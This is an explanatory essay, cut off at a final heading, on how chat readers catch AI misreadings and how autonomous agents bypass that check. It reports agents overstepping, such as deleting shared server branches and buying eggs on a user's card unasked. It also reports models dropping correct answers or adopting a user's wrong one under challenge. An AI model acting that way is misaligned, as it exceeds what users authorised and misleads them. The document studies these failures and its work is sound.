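# The human reader as interpreter of ambiguous instructions to AI systems

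## Chat answers, agent actions and what an instruction leaves unsaid

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. In chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a person types a request and reads the model's answer. Companies also sell the same models as agents, which can act through tools, for example by running commands on a computer, editing files or calling online services. People instruct both in ordinary language, which leaves things out. A person using a chatbot sees how the model interpreted the request before that interpretation has any effect, whereas an agent may act on its interpretation before the person sees it.

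"Clean up the old branches" is a routine request from a programmer. Programmers keep their code in git, a program that records versions, and a branch is a named line of work inside it, such as a half-finished feature. Branches exist both on the programmer's own computer and on a server the whole team shares, and they pile up over the months. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that received almost the same request and issued a command to delete branches on the server, when the user may have meant only the local ones.

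### One answer, or a loop of tool calls

Without tools, a model can only write something. Suppose the chatbot writes a command that would delete every branch on the server older than three months. The programmer reads it and notices the word "server". The programmer can veto the command by ignoring it, or repair it, which means detecting the misreading and correcting it, by typing "no, just the ones on my laptop". Either way the branches are still there. If the command looks right, the programmer pastes it into a terminal and runs it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, point out that research on how people work with AI mostly assumed this arrangement, in which the user judged each output because acting on it was left to the user.

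By contrast, an agent may take several actions before it replies to the user. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model is surrounded by a harness, the software that runs its tool calls and controls when to ask the user. The harness combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model as one long prompt. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is structured text naming something to run. The harness runs any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats, and control returns to the user only when the model produces a message for them.

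The agent's first tool call might list the branches with the date each was last changed. A second might pick out those older than some cut-off, and a third might delete them. The agent then reports that it removed fourteen old branches, and this message may be the first thing the programmer reads. Bolin notes that a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. The main output is often the changed files on the machine, and the message is a record of what was done.

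The model can end its turn with a question to settle what the user meant before it acts. A person who is watching can also interrupt. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the escape key cancels the running tool call, and a typed correction reaches the model as soon as the current calls finish, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Interrupting helps somewhat when a mistake unfolds over ten minutes, but it is little help against a delete command that finishes in a second.

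Permission settings determine how much of the loop runs unattended. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists the choices for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the harness stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, so the programmer sees the delete command before it runs. In Plan mode, the agent explores and proposes changes, normally without editing anything until the user approves. Accept-edits mode allows file edits and a few common file commands without approval, including deletions inside the working folder. Auto mode uses a second model, a classifier, to review actions and block those it rates as going beyond the request. Bypass mode removes nearly all the approval prompts.

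Claude Code used to start in Manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in auto mode since August 14, 2026, and auto is now the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, though the model still asks them when the user's prompt explicitly relies on it doing so.

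OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation for Codex separates what the agent can access from when it must ask for approval. Access can be read-only, limited to the project folder, or unrestricted. The agent can be set to ask before running any command outside a trusted set, only before going beyond the permitted area, or never. If a programmer confines the agent to a folder and blocks the network, the agent can't reach the shared server, however it interprets "old branches".

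How easily a user can undo a wrong guess also depends on where it takes effect. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can rewind an edit. These copies cover only file changes, and Anthropic says that actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments can't be rewound this way.

### How autonomy reduces the chances to step in

Wang and colleagues looked for this difference in incidents from two open repositories, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database. They kept 695 incidents in which a deployed system failed someone who was using or encountering it. They derived 12 kinds of failure from these and coded each incident by how people were involved when the system failed. In 453 incidents the system had low autonomy, meaning that the user took part in each contribution it made. In the other 242, the system took the lead and the person only delegated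 the task, approved proposals or observed what had happened.

All 12 kinds of failure turned up at both levels. What changed with autonomy was their form, and Wang and colleagues trace this to the interval between one point of human involvement and the next. As the interval grows, a wrong answer that the user could push back on becomes a change already made to the user's files, or to someone else's affairs. Five of the kinds concern what a person can see, stop or undo:

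| Kind of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User cannot tell what the system is doing | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| User cannot easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| Problem is visible, but too late to stop the action | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Attempt to stop it or hand over to a human fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or put right the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

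The few low-autonomy cases in the third row are mostly ones where the output reached its audience in the same step that produced it, such as an Apple news summary that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final. An agent works through a sequence of operations, so there could have been time to intervene between them, but in these agent incidents it ran out before anyone could.

Wang and colleagues decline to read these counts as rates, since journalists and repositories tend to record severe or strange cases, and failures that a company catches internally seldom become public. The high-autonomy cases also come mostly from the later years of a corpus that spans 2016 to 2026, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems. The two-level coding is also coarse. It labels a case high autonomy whether the user approves a plan beforehand or sees only a summary afterwards,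 though the user who approves the plan has a chance to object.

In one case, a journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs in the neighbourhood. It bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart and charged about $31 to the journalist's card. Wang and colleagues observe that a system that could only report would have returned a list in response to the same request. This is an inference, because nobody ran the comparison, but it is hard to see what else such a system could have done. The journalist would then have read the list and decided whether to buy and from which shop.

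### What the request leaves open

Intent is what the person wants done, including limits they did not state. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, divides what a user wants into layers. The first is the immediate desire, which the model should take "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, while someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want new content. Behind that desire is a final goal, such as a program that works. The user also has background standards that they might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals. A programmer who wants a bug fixed, for example, expects the code to stay in the same programming language without having to say so.

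An underspecified instruction lacks information needed to carry it out as intended. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides what can be missing into the operation, the object and the scope. The object is the particular file, branch or database to act on, and the scope is how far the action should reach. For example, "Clean up the old branches" leaves all three unclear.

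- The operation could be deleting, or it could be listing the candidates so that the programmer can choose. Sometimes even whether a sentence is an order is open: Anthropic's classifier instructions treat "can we fix this?" as a question.
- The target could be the branches on this computer, those on the shared server, or both.
- The scope depends on "old", which might mean untouched for a month, untouched for a year, or already merged into the main code.

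Two possible operations, three places and three meanings of "old" give eighteen readings of the instruction. Nine involve deletion, and six of those include deletion on the server, which may hold other people's work.

The instruction is therefore also ambiguous. An ambiguous instruction is an underspecified one that fits two or more distinct readings. "Email the report", with no recipient given, is underspecified but not ambiguous, because it doesn't offer distinct readings to choose between. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) build the test tasks in *AM-Bench* around this contrast. One task asks for a precise count of the lines in a file. Its ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, and its version with missing information identifies the file but not what to produce. The researchers make similar changes to the context an agent needs, such as which data source is authoritative, and to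 the constraints on the work, such as which records are off limits. Constraints are easy to overlook because the task looks complete without them. A programmer's instruction can look complete, for example, without "leave my colleagues' branches alone".

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context together fail to determine the intended sequence of actions. The same request can therefore be clear in one setting and underspecified in another. If the project has no shared server, for example, the location is no longer in doubt. If the agent has read a file of project rules that defines an old branch as one merged more than ninety days ago, it knows which branches count as old.

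### The argument in four premises

One can argue from these points that giving a model tools may increase the damage it does, even if the model itself gets no worse.

1. Instructions routinely underdetermine intent. Huang and colleagues give an ordinary reason: users may lack the time or the knowledge to specify the goal, the context and the constraints.
2. Models usually guess rather than ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, describe models that often commit to a single interpretation of an underspecified question, and Ji and colleagues report the same habit in coding agents.
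3. In chat, the reader repaired wrong guesses before they had effects.
4. An agent can carry out a wrong guess before anyone reads it.

A model can become more destructive when someone gives it tools, even if it misreads the same requests as before and is no more likely to ask for clarification.

Let *m* be the share of requests that the model misreads, and *c* the share of those misreadings that a person corrects before they take effect. The share of requests that end in a harmful misreading is at most *m*(1 − *c*), since some misreadings do no harm. In an invented example, a model misreads 5 requests in 100, chat readers correct 99 misreadings in 100, and people supervising an agent correct half. Out of 10,000 requests, the model misreads 500 in either setting, of which 5 take effect in chat and 250 with the agent. The fiftyfold difference comes entirely from *c*, which describes the setting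 in which the model is used.

The first two premises keep *m* well above zero. According to the third, *c* was high in chat, and according to the fourth, it can fall. If any of these premises fails badly, the effect shrinks. The argument also covers only misreadings. An agent that understands an instruction but breaks a limit the user stated is a different problem, and a reader would not have prevented it by clearing up misunderstandings.

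Companies and regulators now have to judge how far years of experience with chatbots are a guide to agents. If the argument holds, a firm whose staff have used a chatbot since 2023 without an accident owes that record to both the model and the people reading its answers, though the firm might reasonably conclude that the model understands its staff. The record is then much weaker evidence of what will happen when people see only the end result. But if people seldom corrected misreadings in chat, because there were few or because they put up with the result, the record is a better guide to agents than the argument suggests.

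## Rejecting a bad answer and repairing a misunderstood request

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot for a command to delete old branches and rejects the answer because it is wrong. Nothing is lost, but the old branches are still there, and the programmer must either delete them by hand or clarify the request. Rejecting the command only required seeing that it was wrong. To repair the request, the programmer must also work out how the chatbot interpreted it and then say something that rules out that interpretation.

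### From a wrong answer to a better request

The programmer in the earlier example wanted to delete only branches on the laptop, but the chatbot's command deletes every branch on the shared server older than three months. The command works, so the programmer has to notice the mistake by comparing the command with what they wanted. A colleague reading the same screen could spot a typing error, but might not know which branches the programmer meant.

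The programmer then looks for the cause and finds that the request didn't include where the branches were. This step depends less on private knowledge, since another model, or anyone who knows git, could list the gaps in the request. But only the programmer can say which of them caused the chatbot's mistake.

Next, the programmer supplies the missing information. Some of it may be in the project's rules. The rest may be known only to the programmer, for example that a colleague has half-finished work on the server, or that the request was only meant to shorten a list on one screen. Rewording the request is then mostly routine. Once told that the programmer means the local branches, the chatbot could write the better request itself.

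Many readers reject all or part of a bad answer without correcting the misunderstanding behind it. If the chatbot writes one line for the laptop and another for the server, the programmer may paste the first, ignore the second and say nothing, whereas an agent would run both. The programmer gets the right result, and the chat contains no sign that anything went wrong.

When people do respond, their corrections take several forms. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) uses "repair" for a direct correction, such as "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python", "reformulation" for putting the same request in other words, and "restart" for beginning a new session within half an hour with a corrected or reworded request. In a wider sense, all three repair a misreading if there was one, but a person may also reword a request because the chatbot understood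 it and answered badly.

### Why repair waits for a reply

In their 1977 paper *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks used "repair" for the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing and understanding. They chose the word over "correction" because often there is no mistake to correct, as when a speaker searches for a name. They also distinguished starting a repair from completing it, because one person may start it and another complete it. In one of their recordings of everyday talk, a listener asks "Met whom?" and the speaker repeats the name. Listeners usually point out the trouble this way and leave the speaker to fix it, sometimes even when they know the right word. A chatbot can likewise start a repair by asking "which branches?", but the user has to complete it.

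Speakers can fix their words while they are still talking or just afterwards. If they don't, and the listener sees no problem either, the misreading comes to light only when the listener responds. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) examines the corrections that follow. In one example, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks an engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer starts pointing out shelters, and the press officer replies that she means the roads, not the shelters.

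Such corrections tend to open with "no", reject the misreading ("I don't mean...") and then give the repair, usually after "I mean". The repair may state a contrast, rephrase the question, offer specific examples or explain the background. For example, a radio host asks a caller who fears driving over bridges what he is afraid of. When he gets no useful answer, the host asks what kind of fear it is and whether the caller expects to drive off the edge. Chat users type similar corrections, but the comparison is only an analogy, since Schegloff analysed talk between people and warned that other settings may organise repair differently.

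Schegloff also noted that to make this kind of correction, a person must understand the reply well enough to see that it rests on a misunderstanding and what the misunderstanding is. Another caller, whose driving licence has been suspended, tells a radio host that he works in a driving school. The host takes him for an instructor and asks what he does there. The caller can't see why the host is asking, so he can only say "Excuse me?" and ask what the question means. The confusion clears up when he happens to mention that he isn't an instructor yet.

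People can also reject what they hear without suspecting that they have misunderstood it. During the Vietnam War, a caller told a radio host that American troops were "there" on behalf of the United Nations. By "there" the caller meant Korea, but the host thought he meant Vietnam. Each rejected what the other said, which did nothing to repair the misunderstanding. They ended up almost shouting, and the host told the caller to check his facts. The host realised what had happened only when the caller rang back later with a page reference from an almanac. Schegloff remarks that the phone-in format gave them this second chance, and that in ordinary life they might never have spoken again.

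Sometimes the listener notices the misunderstanding first. In another of Schegloff's recordings, a civil defence director phones a truck yard manager, greets the person on the line by the manager's first name and asks about requests for trucks. That person is the manager's son, who has the same name, and he says "Oh you want my daddy." This correction also takes an extra turn, because the son learns of his mistake only from what the director says after the greeting.

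The psychologists Clark and Schaefer (1989) argue in *Contributing to Discourse* that a speaker has not asked a question just by uttering it. The listener also has to give evidence of having understood it, which is why the reply matters so much. The two are finished when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. Clark and Schaefer call this grounding. In their main example, one man asks how much Norman gets off, and the other answers "only Friday and Monday". The answer shows that he took the question to be about days off. If he had named a sum of money, the first man would have known at once that he had misunderstood.

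Clark and Schaefer add that people want positive evidence of understanding, not just the absence of trouble. An agent that replies "Sure, I'll clean up the old branches" gives weak evidence, because it only repeats the programmer's words, which fit every reading of the request. Shaikh and colleagues found that models produce many such acknowledgements, which can give a false sense of understanding. The delete command is much better evidence, because it has to specify where the branches are. In chat, the programmer can see the command before it runs, but with an unattended agent they may not see it until it has run. The programmer can still type "I meant the local ones", and the agent may understand, but the branches on the server are already gone. This kind of repair only works if the programmer sees a reply before the agent does anything irreversible.

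*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) combines accounts from nine fields, including linguistics, psychology and engineering. It defines a misunderstanding as a gap between the meaning a speaker sought to convey and the meaning the listener reconstructed, large enough to change what the listener does, concludes or commits to. Such a gap counts as a misunderstanding even if nobody notices it. If someone does notice, the two people may or may not resolve it.

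Abbaschian separates the size of a misunderstanding from its recoverability, or how easily the participants can notice and correct it. A large misreading may be easier to catch because the reply looks absurd. If the programmer considers a branch old after a year and the command uses a cutoff of eleven months, the reply looks ordinary, but the command may delete something the programmer needed. Recoverability falls when people get less feedback or can't clarify immediately.

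In Abbaschian's main scenario, a head of state asks an AI assistant to write to a defence ministry without saying whether the ministry should prepare something or carry it out. The assistant picks the more drastic reading, the ministry's own assistant treats the letter as an order, and the minister reads a summary that no longer contains any hint of doubt. Nobody has a chance to clarify what they meant at any step.

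Abbaschian concludes that AI systems have changed how many misunderstandings people catch, but not how many arise. Abbaschian bases this claim on other people's research and measures neither rate. The closest evidence is an experiment by Corti and Gillespie (2016), in which people started repairs less often when they knew that a machine had produced the words they were answering. The experiment took place years before ChatGPT, and people may try harder to correct a system that can use the correction.

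### What a second attempt adds

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot reads a request correctly 80% of the time, and that the reader catches 90% of the misreadings and never rejects a right answer. If the reader can only reject answers, not repair misunderstood requests, the reader gets a right answer to 80% of requests, discards a wrong one for 18%, and accepts a wrong one for 2%.

If the reader rewords the request once after each discarded answer, and the chatbot is again right 80% of the time, 14.4 of the 18 percentage points of discarded answers are replaced with correct ones. This brings the share of requests answered correctly to 94.4%. The chatbot misreads the remaining 3.6 points a second time. The reader catches nine-tenths of those, so about 3.2% of requests stay unresolved, and the share of requests for which the reader accepts a wrong answer rises to about 2.4%. An agent that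 acts with no reader to check it is right in the same 80% of cases and carries out a misreading in the other 20%.

| Outcome per 1,000 requests | Chat, veto only | Chat, veto and one repair | Agent, no reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right result | 800 | 944 | 800 |
| Wrong answer discarded, task not done | 180 | 32 | 0 |
| Misreading accepted or carried out | 20 | 24 | 200 |

The reader's veto provides nearly all the protection. It cuts the misreadings that get through from 200 to 20, which explains why a chatbot's wrong guesses did little harm. Repair raises that number slightly, because the reader may miss a misreading in each new attempt. But it also completes 144 tasks that would otherwise have failed, which explains why vague requests still worked.

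The second 80% is the shakiest of these assumptions. It may be too low, because the new request contains information that the old one lacked, or too high, because models don't always make good use of a correction. *No that's not what I meant* (Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues) presented the first large set of such corrections for question-answering systems. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) reports that this earlier work showed that the GPT models of the time often failed to take the user's correction into account. If the second attempt succeeds only half the time, the share of right results falls to 89% and about 8% of requests stay unresolved. The share of wrong answers that the reader accepts hardly changes, at 2.9%.

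Repair also gives people a reason to keep writing vague requests. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that people in conversation try to minimise their combined work, not just the speaker's. Saying something rough and fixing it with the listener's help often takes less work than planning a flawless sentence. The balance depends on the medium. People revise letters before sending them because asking for clarification by post is slow. Clark and Brennan also note that some repairs take little effort, others take a lot, and some are impossible.

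Using the same invented figures, suppose a fuller request takes thirty seconds longer to write and prevents every misreading, while correcting a misreading in chat takes a minute. Over 100 requests, the fuller wording adds 50 minutes of writing. Vague wording adds 18 minutes of corrections, plus whatever follows from the two wrong answers that the reader accepts, so a sensible person writes the vague version. If an agent acts on all 20 misreadings, however, the fuller wording saves time once the average misreading takes more than two and a half minutes to put right, and restoring a deleted branch can take much longer than that. In this respect, an instruction to an unattended agent resembles a letter. People who learned in chat that three words and a correction were enough may keep writing that way, at least until a wrong action causes them trouble.

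### Cases that strain the distinction

An approval prompt may offer the reader only "yes" and "no" buttons. If an agent proposes to delete the old branches on the server and the programmer presses "no", the refusal shows that the programmer objects, but not whether the objection is to the place, the age limit or deleting anything at all. The programmer can keep refusing until the agent happens to propose the right thing, but these are only rejections, and each new proposal is still a guess. If the buttons instead read "this computer", "the server" and "both", choosing one tells the agent what the programmer meant. A person can therefore repair a misunderstood request without typing, as long as the answer conveys something about the intent.

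Lachenmaier and colleagues ran a test that comes close to pressing "no". They gave five models from 2024 and 2025 about 5,100 maths problems, roughly half of them unsolvable, and in one condition answered each solution with only "Are you sure?". When GPT-4o had got a solvable problem wrong, it stuck to its wrong answer more than 70% of the time. A DeepSeek model corrected most of its wrong answers to solvable problems, but it kept only 57% of the answers that had been right. A reader who objects by mistake can thus lose a good answer, and the figures above don't count such losses. A bare "no" probably helps even less when a request leaves out the place, because the model then lacks information it needs, whereas a solvable maths problem contains everything needed to solve it.

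Other readers don't know what they want until they see a draft. Someone asks for a farewell speech for a colleague, reads a funny one and realises that it ought to be serious. "Make it serious" looks like a repair, but the chatbot may not have misread anything, because the person had no view about the tone when they asked. Abbaschian lists this case, where the speaker has not yet settled on a meaning, among the causes of misunderstanding. The evidence is indirect, and Abbaschian concedes that none of this research was designed to explain misunderstanding. It includes an analysis of 959 corrections that speakers made to their own words, some of which replaced the message itself and not just its wording.

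A correction is a repair if the person could have answered "funny or serious?" before seeing the draft, because they had an intent and the chatbot misread it. If they couldn't have answered, they are changing the request. Shaikh and colleagues separately classify messages such as "Can you make it longer?" as follow-ups, which build on an answer without treating it as a misunderstanding. A programmer who wants to protect a colleague's branches would say so if the agent asked, so a clarifying question could make a repair unnecessary. The person with the speech needs a draft to react to, and their reaction comes too late if an agent has already emailed the funny version to the whole office.

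A reader who adopts the chatbot's misreading is harder to classify. The programmer meant branches that nobody had touched for a year, but the chatbot writes a command that removes branches already merged into the main code, and describes these as the old ones. The programmer finds this reasonable and runs the command. If the programmer weighed the new definition and preferred it, the intent has changed and no misunderstanding remains. By Clark and Schaefer's standard, the two sides now understand each other well enough for the purpose.

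But the programmer may have adopted the chatbot's sense of "old" without noticing, and may later miss a merged branch that was only a month old. In that case, the reader used neither a veto nor a repair, although the reply was in plain view. Abbaschian warns that the usual signs of agreement can confirm a misreading, because people readily take silence for assent. Schegloff likewise observed that a speaker who lets a misreading pass may seem to endorse it. In a chat log, the exchange looks like a success. If a chatbot explains its wrong reading persuasively, readers could therefore catch fewer misreadings than the invented figures assume. If they caught only half instead of 90%, then with a veto alone they would accept a wrong answer to 10% of their requests instead of 2%.

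## How often chat users corrected misread requests

No log records the misreadings that chat users missed, so researchers have counted how often users corrected the chatbot. Users did this often, but it is harder to tell from the counts how many misreadings there were or what share of them users caught.

### Corrections in the logs

Shaikh and colleagues compared three sets of written conversations. They used 55,344 from WildChat, which contains chats with OpenAI's models from people who agreed to be recorded in exchange for free access. Another 13,100 came from Bing Chat, a Microsoft service that also ran on OpenAI's models. The remaining 490 came from MultiWOZ, in which one person asks for things such as a cheap hotel in the east of a city and another person plays the assistant.

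GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled every turn. To check it, three of the researchers labelled 30 conversations by hand. After a round of discussion, their agreement reached 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.75 out of 1 against their labels. That is decent, but the 108 hand-labelled messages included only ten repairs, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model labels repairs, which matter most here.

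The table gives the share of each party's turns. The middle column covers both chatbots.

| Type of turn | With a chatbot | With a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User repairs | 18% | 3% |
| User reformulates | 5% | 4% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |

Nearly a quarter of what people typed to a chatbot was a repair or reformulation, compared with 7% when the assistant was human. Chatbot users also clarified three times as often as the chatbots did.

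Human assistants clarified no more often than the models (last row), so the clarification counts don't explain why they needed less correcting, but their follow-up questions might. The human assistants' users asked 1.7 times as many follow-ups as the assistants did, while chatbot users asked nearly 16 times as many as the models. The hand-labellers' early disagreements were largely about telling follow-ups from clarifications. A question like "Which part of town?" could go under either label, and it can prevent a misreading whichever label it gets.

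The tasks probably matter too. A person can describe the hotel they want in a line, but can seldom describe a story or a computer program that briefly. Shaikh and colleagues warn that the differences between the datasets make direct comparison difficult.

Some users started a new conversation instead. Among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7% of sessions began by repairing or rewording an instruction from the previous half hour. Shaikh and colleagues say this is higher than the rate of repair within a conversation, which is hard to reconcile with their own figure of 18%.

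Corrections also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, the chance of a correction was 0.12 at the start of a conversation and 0.30 immediately after another correction. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. Shaikh and colleagues take this as a sign that early failures lead to more failures. But hard requests and exacting users may also produce several corrections each, without the first causing the second. If about three in ten corrections were immediately followed by another, at most about seven in ten resolved the problem, and fewer if some users gave up.

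*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorts WildChat messages differently and reports a higher figure. It classifies 26.5% of user messages as new attempts at the same request with feedback, and another 4.8% as new attempts without feedback. These figures cover only conversations with several turns, so they exclude users who stopped after one answer, whether or not they were satisfied.

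### Whether the model could have asked first

A clarifying question at the start would have spared users some of these corrections. Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark, RIFTS, to test whether models ask for clarification when they need it and not otherwise.

To find suitable requests, the researchers trained a small model to predict from a user's message alone what the user would do next, regardless of the chatbot's reply. The model was only modestly accurate, scoring 0.61 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They kept the 1,740 requests for which its predictions were both correct and confident. One was "I need to remove a heart", with no further context. Others need no discussion, such as a request to convert one type of data to another in the programming language Rust.

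A model passes by asking for clarification when the user would otherwise have had to correct or clarify something, asking a follow-up question when the user would have built on the answer, and asking nothing on the remaining requests. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% that Shaikh and colleagues give for random choice. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and about 2% of the others. A program that never asked anything would have scored 24%, since roughly a quarter of the test requests needed no question.

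The models could ask for clarification. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models tested, scored 54% on RIFTS when a forecaster determined when to instruct it to ask. A similar forecaster had selected the test requests, so the gain somewhat overstates the method's benefit. RIFTS also doesn't directly measure misreading, since a model that correctly guessed what the user meant by removing a heart would still fail for not asking.

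### What the failed requests lacked

Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, identified WildChat turns in which a user showed dissatisfaction. A language model rewrote the user's previous message, using the conversation up to that point but not the complaint, and a chatbot answered the new version. GPT-4o then compared the new answer with the original.

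When GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and answered them, the new answer won about 80% of the time. The original answers came from WildChat's older models, so this result doesn't show that better wording alone would have prevented most of the complaints. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that a stronger model beat the original WildChat answer in about nine out of ten comparisons without any rewriting. Sarkar and colleagues' own results also suggest that the answering model mattered. When the small model Llama 3 8B both rewrote and answered, the new answer won only 36% of the time, but when GPT-4o answered Llama's rewrites, this rose to 59%.

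Five of the researchers checked the rewrites in 100 conversations, with at least two people judging each. They judged that 74% of the rewrites strongly preserved what the user wanted, and another 21% did so to some extent. In 74 conversations, they could identify assumptions the rewriter had made about the user's goals. They considered these assumptions very plausible in 65% of those cases, but found no clear link between plausible assumptions and better answers. We would expect this if the missing detail was particular to the user. For example, "old branches" could plausibly mean branches nobody has touched for a year, but a given programmer may mean something else.

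Rewrites also worked better in longer conversations. GPT-4o-mini's new answers won 68% of the time in conversations with fewer than five turns and 81% of the time in longer ones, where the user had supplied more of what the first message left out. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that a model should ask a question early in a conversation instead of guessing.

### Corrections that did not take hold

A user can correct a misreading and still not get what they asked for. Whether a correction works depends a lot on the model, as Lachenmaier and colleagues found in an experiment where users challenged five models' answers to maths problems. Besides asking "Are you sure?", the researchers tried naming the doubtful answer and proposing a different one. GPT-4o kept its wrong answers about as often under these challenges as under the bare question, and Microsoft's Phi-4 kept its wrong answers at least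 as often as GPT-4o did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its right answers to solvable problems but corrected fewer than a quarter of its wrong ones.

The proposed answer was always 36, which was never correct. On the unsolvable problems, Claude adopted it 1,127 times out of 2,600. GPT-4o showed no tendency to adopt it.

The unsolvable problems resemble underspecified requests, because the models usually produced a number when they should have pointed out the difficulty. The two cases differ when the user objects, since a user can be wrong about a sum, but one who says "I meant the local branches" is the authority on what they meant. When a model has misread the user's intent, sticking to its first answer is therefore the more worrying fault.

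In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) examined how a first guess affects the rest of a conversation. They broke 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. One conversation opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" In later turns, the user reveals how many snowballs Jay needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt.

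Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were an average of 39% lower when the instruction was spread over several turns than when it was given all at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the drop came mostly from spreading the information over several turns. Models tended to fill the gaps with assumptions, offer a full answer and then build on that answer even when new information contradicted it. On the coding and maths tasks, models averaged 31 out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when they waited until the last fifth.

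Restating everything at the end helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 with the full instruction, 59 when the user gave it in pieces, and 77 when the user finished by restating all the pieces. The earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation and apparently affected the later ones. Laban and colleagues advise users to gather their requirements into one message and start a new chat. Some WildChat users who restarted may have learned from experience that this works better.

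In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran four of the tasks on newer models, with the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2's performance still fell from over 90% to 48.5%. But they object that the simulated users never challenge a wrong assumption and just supply the next fact, which the model may take as approval of its guess. If they are right, the benchmark is a poor guide to how ordinary chats ended, though a better one to what happens when a person keeps supplying information and nobody corrects the first reading.

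*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) considers what an assistant should do when a user rejects a result without saying why. The cause may be several turns back. In the paper's example, a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite. Every flight it proposes is then wrong, but it can't tell from the rejection alone which recorded requirement to drop.

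The Loci method considers each thing the user might want and works out which recorded requirements would have ruled it out. Suppose the assistant has recorded "before 6 p.m." and "direct", and the user rejects its proposal. Loci might then assign a 60% chance that the user wants a direct evening flight, 30% an earlier flight with a stop, and 10% an evening flight with a stop. "Before 6 p.m." conflicts with the first and third possibilities, so it has a 70% chance of being wrong. "Direct" conflicts with the second and third, so it has a 40% chance. These figures can add up to more than 100% because both requirements may be wrong. The assistant drops a requirement that is very likely to be wrong, asks the user about a doubtful one, and otherwise carries on.

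The researchers tested this on a version of Twenty Questions in which Llama 3.1 8B had to guess what a simulated user had in mind. After a wrong guess, reaching the right answer took about 8 further interactions on average with Loci, 20 when checking the most recent inference first, and 42 when starting from nothing. (Laban and colleagues also advise starting again, but their users carry everything they have said into the new chat.) Llama was also poor at identifying its own mistakes. With the same repair procedure, recovery took 41% fewer interactions when Loci chose what to check than when Llama did.

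These numbers come from a game with a small model, a fixed goal and a known list of possible answers. They still give a sense of how much harder an error is to fix when someone rejects an answer without saying what is wrong. A chat user who notices the wrong departure time can point it out in one message, so the assistant doesn't have to search for the error.

### What the counts leave out

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) dates the WildChat conversations to between April 2023 and May 1, 2024, and names GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 as the main models. Today's models probably misread fewer of the same requests, though people may also give them harder ones. The 18% repair rate therefore can't be applied to current chatbots.

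Some of the corrections had nothing to do with intent. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) labels criticism such as "you made a calculation mistake" separately from messages that clear up ambiguity or misunderstanding. Shaikh and colleagues have no separate label for criticism, so they may have counted some of it as repairs. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which codes students' messages to ChatGPT, has a category only for cases where the chatbot misread what the student wanted. It includes "No i mean without using boolean" but not "write that in simpler words". Applying that stricter category to WildChat would probably lower the count.

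Chat logs miss corrections that users make outside the conversation. *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports interviews with 16 chatbot users. Eight described rephrasing or repeating a request that had failed, five mentioned restarting the conversation, and four mentioned trying a different model. When someone takes the request to another company's chatbot or fixes the answer by hand, the original log ends with the wrong answer and no complaint. Inexperienced users often gave up, sometimes because they didn't know they could give feedback.

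These errors push in opposite directions, and nobody knows their sizes. Even a perfect count of corrections would measure only roughly *m* × *c*, where *m* is the share of requests misread and *c* is the share of misreadings corrected. A high figure can mean that models misread many requests, that readers corrected nearly every misreading, or both. The logs therefore support the claim that people often repaired requests, but not that they repaired most of the misreadings.

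### Judging a conversation by how it ended

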